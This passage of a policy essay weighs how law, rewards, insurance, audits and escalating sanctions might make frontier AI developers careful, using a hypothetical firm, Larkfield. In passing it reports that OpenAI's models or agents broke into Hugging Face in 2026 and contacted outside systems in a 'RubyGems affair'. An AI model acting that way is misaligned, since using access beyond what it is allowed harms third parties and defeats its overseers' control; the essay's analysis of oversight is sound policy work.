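But the argument assumes that the penalty reflects the harm. If an accident would do $1 billion of damage, SB 53's expected penalty of $250,000 matches the expected harm from a breach only if the breach raises the chance of the accident by one in 4,000. As far as anyone knows, nobody in the legislature made that calculation, and a single cap of $1 million can't be right for every breach. Companies also lobby over the laws that regulate them, and a company that helped keep a penalty low can't fairly cite it as proof that the public doesn't mind breaches.

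The fine also goes to the wrong people. If Larkfield skips a test, takes Denholm's customers and pays California the fine, Denholm has still lost those customers because it obeyed the law. The people who depend on the grid get nothing for a risk they never agreed to.

American company law mostly rejects Easterbrook and Fischel's advice. In *Miller v. AT&T* (1974), shareholders sued because the company had not collected $1.5 million that the Democratic National Committee owed it. A federal appeals court held that if this amounted to an illegal campaign gift, the directors could be liable even if they had thought it good for business. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, treats directors as disloyal to their company if they knowingly make it break the law. These duties are hard to enforce, though, because shareholders usually have to bring the suit, and those who profit from a breach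 have little reason to.

### Can a company hold a reason of its own?

Even if a company ought to obey the law because it is the law, it may not be the kind of thing that can. A company doesn't feel guilty or tired. Perhaps only its managers can accept a rule, and "Larkfield accepts the law" is just a loose way of saying that they do.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organised group can hold views that most of its members do not share. Suppose a three-person committee at Larkfield must hold back a model if the model could attack a power grid and its safeguards are too weak. The members vote as follows.

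| | Could the model attack a grid? | Are the safeguards too weak? | Hold the model back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of safety | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Head of engineering | Yes | No | No |
| Head of policy | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee's majority views are inconsistent, even though each member's views are consistent. Most members think the model is dangerous, most think the safeguards are too weak, and most want to release it. To avoid this, the committee could vote only on the first two questions and accept whatever follows. It would then hold the model back, although two of its three members would have released it. List and Pettit think a group that keeps its judgments consistent in this way, and acts on them, is an agent in its own right. They also think we can hold it responsible if it faces choices that matter morally, can understand them and controls what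 it does.

A procedure like this could do for Larkfield what Ann's resolution does for her. If the committee may vote only on the danger and the safeguards, Denholm's launch date is not one of the questions it decides, however much its members think about it. The committee's rules would then exclude the launch date in the way Raz describes. A company could also show Hart's signs of acceptance. Engineers would criticise a colleague who skipped a test, even if no outsider would have noticed, and their managers would not punish them for the criticism.

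The procedure is easier to defeat than it looks. A head of engineering who badly wants the release can vote that the model is harmless, regardless of the test results. The people who control the company can also change rules that become burdensome, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. List and Pettit show that a company can hold a view of its own, but its leaders decide how long it holds that view.

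### Reaching inside the company

The American legal scholar Christopher Stone thought that law could take advantage of this. In *Where the Law Ends* (1975), he argued that lawmakers had wrongly treated companies like people, threatening them from outside. A fine on a company may never affect the person who made the decision. But lawmakers can reorganise a company in ways they can't reorganise a mind. They can require it to create a particular post, collect particular information, and deliver it to somebody with the power to act on it. Stone also wanted some directors to represent the public.

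If a rule like Stone's had been in force before the RubyGems affair, OpenAI would have had to record its agents' contacts with outside systems and name an officer required to read the record.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make a similar case for AI on different grounds. They want frontier AI laws to apply to large developers instead of to models that cross a threshold of computing power. For example, a law could cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing advanced general-purpose AI. They argue that the computing power used in training is a poor guide to danger. In 2024 OpenAI's small o1-mini model beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming, partly because it could spend longer working on each question.

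Some dangers don't come from any one model. A spy could steal a valuable training method, an employee could sabotage the safety systems, or a company could quietly abolish an internal check. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers with banks, where a failure in the company's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug usually can't change in that way once it has left the factory. They also warn against a law that applies only after a company has found a dangerous ability in a model, because it would give companies a reason not to look.

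They leave open what such a law should require beyond some transparency. Their options include a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, independent auditors for the riskiest decisions and, most strictly, constant government inspection like that at nuclear plants. They think courts could deal with companies that split themselves up to stay below the threshold. They admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers.

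Parts of this already exist, since most of SB 53's duties fall only on large companies. The White House Accord's safety teams and board committees are close to what Stone had in mind, but they are voluntary.

Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that any of this would make a developer accept the law, but Hart's theory suggests how it might. As Shapiro explains, Hart thought a legal system can exist even if many citizens obey only from fear, provided its officials accept the rules. Similarly, a company may not need every manager to accept a safety law. If a statute creates the post of chief risk officer and defines the job, the officer has an ordinary reason to take the internal point of view, because the company pays her to apply the rule. The chief executive can still think like the bad man, as long as he can't overrule her.

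### When the compliance office only performs

The danger is that the chief risk officer produces reports and nothing else. In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman describes a similar problem in American employment law. Employers responded to civil rights laws by creating anti-discrimination policies, offices and complaint procedures, many of which did little to change who got hired or promoted. Judges then began to treat the existence of these structures as evidence that an employer had behaved fairly. A court deciding whether Larkfield took its framework seriously might likewise treat a large safety department as evidence that it did.

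But required posts can also work. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared the methods 708 American workplaces used over three decades to get more women and Black people into management. Training managers about bias and grading them on diversity did the least. Making particular people responsible, through a dedicated manager, a committee or a plan, did the most and also improved the results of the other methods. The methods also worked better at employers subject to federal affirmative action rules, which typically put a manager in charge of compliance.

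That is encouraging for Stone, but counting the women in management shows whether the person responsible is succeeding, whereas nobody can count the disasters that a chief risk officer prevents. Legislators would have to look at her powers instead. She would need the power to hold a release without the chief executive's consent, and to see test results before anyone edits them. Her pay could not depend on launching on time, and only the independent directors should be able to dismiss her. SB 53 gives nobody inside the company the power to stop a release.

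## Must commercial and reputational incentives change before law can work?

A chief risk officer who can stop a release still works for a company that earns more by releasing. Some people conclude that governments are wrong to start with rules and should change companies' incentives first.

1. Companies mostly pursue money and standing.
2. When a rule costs a company both, the company finds a way around it or gets politicians to weaken it.
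3. Such a rule therefore changes little, or doesn't last.
4. So governments should first make careful development profitable and admired, and only then make it compulsory.

Colorado and New York support the second step, since both weakened AI laws before they took effect. The 1970 US limits on car emissions count against it, because carmakers fought them and won delays but not repeal. The Clean Water Act also survived opposition, according to Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Federal enforcement fell to 27% of its 1977 peak early in Ronald Reagan's presidency, but the cuts provoked a backlash, and by 1984 enforcement was 30% above that peak.

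The fourth step does not specify who would change the incentives. Customers might, but a government would have to use tax credits or purchasing rules, which are also laws. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether rewards should come before duties and penalties.

### Paying companies to be careful

In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, proposes starting with rewards. Few politicians in Washington want to restrict American developers while China competes with them, and a tax credit would not restrict them. Rewards might also produce knowledge that lawmakers lack. Scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, so a company can present gains in capability as progress on safety. If rewards led to better tests, later laws could require them, and courts could treat using them as part of the "reasonable care" that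 a company owes.

Arbel's model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which used a tax credit to encourage American drug companies to look for treatments for rare diseases. The companies already had money, but the credit made rare diseases worth spending some of it on, and hundreds of drugs followed. Arbel thinks AI safety is neglected in the same way. OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, then gave it 1% to 2%. Wang and Soni report that about 6% of Anthropic's research computing went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026.

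This kind of credit makes safety research cheaper but doesn't reduce what companies lose by delaying. In Gan's model, developers who had to do more safety research responded by moving faster.

Arbel's proposed tax credit for customers would be a stronger incentive. Suppose buyers of certified AI services got 10% back through their taxes. If Larkfield, with revenue of $68 billion a year, lost its certificate and had to match the discount itself, it would lose up to $570 million a month, close to the $680 million of monthly revenue that a month's lead might bring. The true figure would be lower, because only American taxpayers could claim the credit. A reward big enough to compete with racing is also expensive, and this one could cost the Treasury billions of dollars a year for Larkfield's customers alone. Officials would also have to decide which models counted as safe, and nobody can yet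 measure safety well.

Arbel hopes that prestige, conferred through medals and public rankings, will provide some of the incentive more cheaply. One precedent is a federal award for quality that carries no cash. A study commissioned by the agency that runs it estimated benefits of about $820 for every dollar spent. Another is a workplace-safety scheme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages, though safe workplaces are also the most likely to join.

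Arbel's main example is Volvo, which introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, let its competitors use the design, and became one of the most admired names in the industry. But seat belts spread slowly. Ford had already tried selling them for $9 in 1956, and cut back the campaign when it failed to win customers. Federal law didn't require belts in new cars until 1968, and three-point belts took decades to become universal. A seat belt also protects the person who buys the car, whereas testing whether an AI model could help attack power grids mostly protects strangers.

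Braithwaite (2002), in *Rewards and Regulation*, argues that rewards work less well in regulation than in markets. In a competitive market, a company usually has to offer a better product. When officials hand out the reward, the company may find it easier to influence them, for instance by persuading them that capability research is really safety research. Arbel recognises this danger and wants audits to prevent it, but thinks few companies would risk their reputation for a modest subsidy. Arbel also accepts that rewards alone may not bring every company up to a high standard, and intends them to prepare for mandates.

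### The race to the top

Anthropic has popularised the idea of a "race to the top", which doesn't require government. In such a race, a leading developer shows that it can be both careful and successful, customers and staff come to expect the same care from other companies, and rivals copy it. This works fairly well for faults that customers notice. If a model starts giving unreliable answers, its developer hears about it within hours and has a strong reason to fix it before users leave.

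Safety frameworks have spread partly in this way, but Meta published its first one 17 months after Anthropic. Rivals didn't copy Anthropic's promise to pause, and Anthropic has since dropped it. The companies slowest to adopt such measures matter most, since one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe.

A race to the top also requires people to believe the leading company. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, argues that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates from deep inside it. A company that advertises its caution also reminds customers of the danger. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, reports that airlines found that voicing a fear about themselves was worse than saying nothing.

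Anthropic's warnings have earned it little public trust in polls. More than three-quarters of young Americans did not trust Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI, compared with about 70% each for Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). Amodei did better than Altman among registered voters, with unfavourable views exceeding favourable ones by 33 points, against 51 for Altman. But 59% of those voters either trusted none of eight large companies to develop AI responsibly or weren't sure which to trust most, according to Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026).

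### Law as the thing that changes incentives

The opposing view is that law can work before incentives improve because it creates many of the better incentives itself. As the fine on Larkfield and Denholm showed, a common rule with a large enough penalty can make caution profitable as soon as it takes effect, even if neither company has changed its mind. If Greenberg is right about fairness, Denholm's compliance also gives Larkfield a moral reason to comply.

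Among writers on AI, Gan and Felstead come closest to this view. Both think a binding limit would do what companies can't do separately. Anthropic, which won't slow down alone, takes a similar position.

Law can also create a market for safety. Ayres and Braithwaite quote the business scholar Michael Porter, who argued that strict product standards push companies to improve and help them sell abroad. They add that Western buyers would not compete for medicines from the Soviet republics, where regulators demanded little. A drug company's good reputation depends partly on the law requiring proof before a drug can be sold.

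Legislators still have to pass such a law, and the companies it would bind will lobby them. This is Arbel's strongest point, because even a perfect rule has no effect if legislators don't pass it. But political support can change faster than a company's incentives, as the Clean Water Act shows.

Disclosure and liability, two other ways in which law changes incentives, depend on how other people respond. A published safety report affects Larkfield's sales only if its readers care about the danger and can buy from another company.

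### Whom do markets punish?

Economists can estimate how much a scandal damages a company's reputation. They measure how far its market value falls when the news breaks, beyond what market-wide movements explain, and subtract what the company pays in fines, damages and repairs. The rest is the reputational penalty, the amount investors expect the company to lose because people will trust it less.

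Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, compared the fall in market value of companies that broke environmental laws with the legal penalties they faced. The two were about equal, so almost none of the loss could be attributed to reputation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the study and confirmed the result. In more recent cases, they found smaller falls in value and still no significant reputational penalty.

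Fraud is very different from pollution. In 1993 Karpoff and Lott found that lost reputation made up most of the cost to companies accused of fraud. When a company turns out to have falsified its accounts, lost reputation makes up about two-thirds of the fall in its value and is more than seven times the legal penalty. The likely explanation is that fraud harms the people a company deals with. Cheated customers stop buying, and others worry that they will be cheated too. Pollution may harm people who have never bought anything from the company.

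An AI catastrophe looks more like pollution than fraud. If Larkfield's model helps an intruder black out a city, most of the victims will be people who never chose Larkfield. Its customers might even value the model's skill with industrial software. Leaked customer data or an agent that deletes a client's files would be closer to fraud, and developers already have strong commercial reasons to prevent them.

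The comparison has limits, because no polluter in these studies killed a million people. After a disaster on that scale, customers and governments would surely turn against the company responsible. They would probably turn against its rivals too, as Anthropic has warned its investors. Larkfield would therefore bear only part of the reputational damage from its own carelessness, and Denholm would bear some of it however careful it had been.

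Share prices also don't reflect everything managers care about. Braithwaite and Brent Fisse interviewed executives at large corporations that had been through scandals. Serious financial damage was uncommon, and few executives had feared it, but the executives still cared deeply about their own reputation and their company's. Public criticism may therefore influence a developer's managers even when it doesn't cost the company money.

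### What customers and investors have rewarded

The clearest case of customers responding to a developer's principles came in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for certain offensive operations. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI took over the work under a contract worth up to $200 million. Claude, which had ranked 124th among American iPhone apps on 28 January, reached first place on 28 February, according to estimates from Sensor Tower (2026), an app-data company. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in the App Store rose by 775% that day, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.

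ChatGPT, however, fell only to second place, and a ranking based on a few days of downloads is a poor guide to lasting revenue. The users were also reacting to a public dispute about war. Nobody has seen a similar rush towards a company because it tested its models more thoroughly.

The same episode shows that government purchasing can work against restraint. Arbel would give careful developers priority for federal contracts, and an official buyer could insist on tests that ordinary customers never ask about. But governments buy for their own purposes, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report based on Politico's. Anthropic has since warned investors that its views on safety and regulation could lead to investigations and unfavourable treatment in government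 purchasing. A $200 million contract is also only about a day's revenue for a company of Larkfield's size.

Business customers seem to reward a narrower kind of trust. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports a survey of technology chiefs at 100 large companies by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a stake in OpenAI. About 65% preferred established suppliers, citing trust along with easier purchasing and integration. They also said that rapid improvements in capability had driven their use of AI. Trust here probably means that a supplier will keep data secure and stay in business. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, yet OpenAI's revenue for that quarter was nearly three times the previous year's. Customers did not obviously punish the company, though new models and price cuts may have hidden the loss of some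 of them.

Investors have been no stricter. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the returns on safety spending as unclear, though it predicts that "the market will reward" trustworthy systems. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. Investors funded it at a valuation of about $2 trillion. They could hardly have rewarded Anthropic for spending more on safety, because it did not disclose how much it spends. A law requiring developers to publish that figure would at least let investors compare them.

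Staff may have more influence than either group, as OpenAI employees' anger over Greg Brockman's political donations suggests. But that complaint was about politics, and cases where staff pressure delayed a model are harder to find.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

A court can make Larkfield pay for harm to strangers even if reputation doesn't. Shavell showed that the threat of liability is weaker when the harm exceeds what the company owns. Compulsory insurance is a common remedy, because an insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it.

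Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines whether insurance would reduce harm from frontier AI. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research. Insurance by itself makes people less careful because somebody else will pay for their losses, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by inspecting clients, charging careless ones more, leaving them to pay part of each loss, or refusing to cover them. Insurance reduces harm only when these measures outweigh the moral hazard.

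Insurers currently have little reason to inspect AI developers for catastrophic risks, because they don't cover those risks. Trout expects nearly all existing policies to exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which would leave a blackout caused by Larkfield's model uninsured. CBS News reports that Anthropic has told investors it may not be able to get adequate insurance.

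Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Google or Microsoft could pay that much without insurance, so a policy would do little to solve Shavell's problem for the largest developers. Trout thinks insurance could still help by counteracting founders' overconfidence and the pressure to win market share.

The price of insurance alone would not achieve this. Suppose Larkfield has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion in insured damage. A fair premium would be $200 million, or about a day's revenue. If better tests halved the risk, Larkfield would save $100 million a year, far less than it might earn from a month's lead. An insurer's refusal to provide cover would matter much more if the law barred Larkfield from releasing a model without it, because the insurer could then delay the release, much as a licensing office could.

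Trout therefore recommends a law that requires insurance only for catastrophes and encourages the largest developers to share one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. Each member would help pay for the others' accidents, so Larkfield would have a reason to want Denholm inspected, and the insurer could demand the same precautions from both. Competing insurers might instead attract customers by charging too little. Trout would also forbid a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it alone owns.

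A mutual's owners might still prefer mild inspections, since they all want to release quickly. If they used the mutual to agree on delays, they might also face the antitrust problem, unless the statute dealt with it. An insurer would also have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base a premium.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests raising more money through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose some or all of their investment if a specified disaster happens. But developers know far more than outsiders about how likely a disaster is, so investors may not want to buy them. The paper also considers making the rest of the industry pay what a bankrupt developer cannot. It favours strict liability for certain catastrophes, under which the developer pays even if it was not careless. Insurers would then gain more by making the technology safer than by helping clients look careful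 in court.

### An audit as a defence in court

California tried a gentler approach in September 2026 with two laws about auditors. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law must register from 2029. Auditors may not check their own earlier work, and their reports must describe whether the company followed its internal safety standards. Under SB 813, auditors with proven expertise can apply for a higher status as "independent verification organizations". According to Mondaq, Governor Newsom has since ordered officials to publish the criteria for this status by May 2027.

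SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an auditor, but it offers a small reward to those that do. In the text GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives, an audit that followed an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI model. The 2025 version might have shielded companies with certified models from liability, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. That would have given companies a stronger incentive to get certified, but it would also have weakened the threat of liability for a model that an auditor had wrongly approved.

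Suppose Larkfield thinks it has a one-in-twenty chance of facing a $2 billion lawsuit, and that an audit would cut its chance of losing the case from 60% to 45%. The audit is then worth $15 million to Larkfield, probably more than it costs. But if the auditor finds a fault that would take a month to fix, Larkfield would have little financial reason to wait. An ignored warning would help the plaintiffs, but if it raised the chance of losing from 60% to 90%, the expected cost would rise by $30 million, which is still small beside the value of a month's lead. Larkfield's lawyers might also protect it by giving the auditor a narrower question.

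The audits also share a weakness with SB 53. They are meant to check compliance with state law, which for a frontier developer mostly means following a framework it wrote itself. An auditor could truthfully report that Larkfield had kept all its promises, even though those promises were vague.

It is also difficult to keep auditors independent. SB 813 lets auditors take money from the company they assess, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result, but the company can still choose a different auditor the next year. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also relied on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Senator Jerry McNerney's website. METR may well have been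 impartial, but few organisations could afford to repeat the investigation without OpenAI's help.

### Persuasion with penalties behind it

Ayres and Braithwaite offer a way to resolve the argument about whether incentives or law should come first. They think managers have several motives, with "profit-maximizing selves and law-abiding selves" that prevail at different moments. A regulator who relies only on persuasion will be cheated by companies focused on profit. A regulator who mostly punishes will offend companies that meant to comply, spend its budget in court, and teach the industry to look for loopholes.

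One solution is for regulators to start with cooperation, punish a company that cheats, and forgive it once it complies. The political scientist John Scholz showed that this strategy, called tit-for-tat, does well when a regulator and a company face a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* sets out his pyramid of sanctions, which builds on this strategy. Regulators do most of their work at the bottom and move up one level each time a company refuses to cooperate. Frontier AI law has only some of these levels.

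| Braithwaite's example, from the bottom up | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Companies write their own frameworks and report to the state | Informal dialogue and requests for information |
| Warning letter | No set procedure | Formal request to comply or reduce a risk |
| Civil penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Criminal penalty | None | None |
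| Suspending a licence or closing a plant | None | Order to restrict or withdraw a model |
| Revoking a licence | None | Order to recall a model |

On this theory, severe sanctions must exist from the start, even though regulators use them last. Larkfield listens to a polite request because it knows what would follow if it refused. Braithwaite warns that if legislators "lop the tops off" the pyramid, both persuasion and self-regulation will work less well. California's pyramid has very little above the bottom, so its officials have little leverage when they try to persuade companies.

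A single drastic power isn't enough either. Braithwaite gives the example of an agency whose only power is to take a television station off the air. Because everyone knows it will hardly ever do this, its threats carry little weight. Companies could similarly doubt that the EU would withdraw a popular model, but the EU can impose fines first.

The evidence for the pyramid is suggestive but thin. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and colleagues found a group that had enormous powers but almost never used them, such as the central bank and the broadcasting tribunal, whose style a consumer advocate's lawyer called "regulation by raised eyebrows". The study could not measure whether these agencies achieved more than others, and a regulator that never punishes anyone may be either respected or timid. Regulators elsewhere have often found gradual escalation hard to carry out.

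The theory suits AI in one way, because Braithwaite recommends more persuasion in industries where technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. But escalating slowly is dangerous in a race. The European Commission has spent its first four months on requests for information. At four months for each of the six levels, it would need two years to get through the top level, longer than the takeoff period in Gan's model. A regulator would have to skip levels when the danger was great, and it could do that only if it noticed the violation in time.

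Punishing Larkfield alone would also hand its customers to Denholm. Braithwaite addresses this with a second pyramid, which applies to a whole industry. The government begins by letting companies regulate themselves, then enforces rules that the companies write, and finally imposes its own rules with automatic punishment. Because every company would suffer if the government moved up a level, each has a reason to press the others to behave. Braithwaite has since added a matching pyramid of supports, in which the best companies raise their own standards and pull the others up. His approach therefore includes Arbel's rewards and the race to the top as well as penalties.

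SB 53 is already close to the second level, since California enforces frameworks that developers write. The White House Accord is at the lowest level. It doesn't specify what the government will do if companies break their promises, so none of the six companies has much reason to make sure the other five keep theirs.
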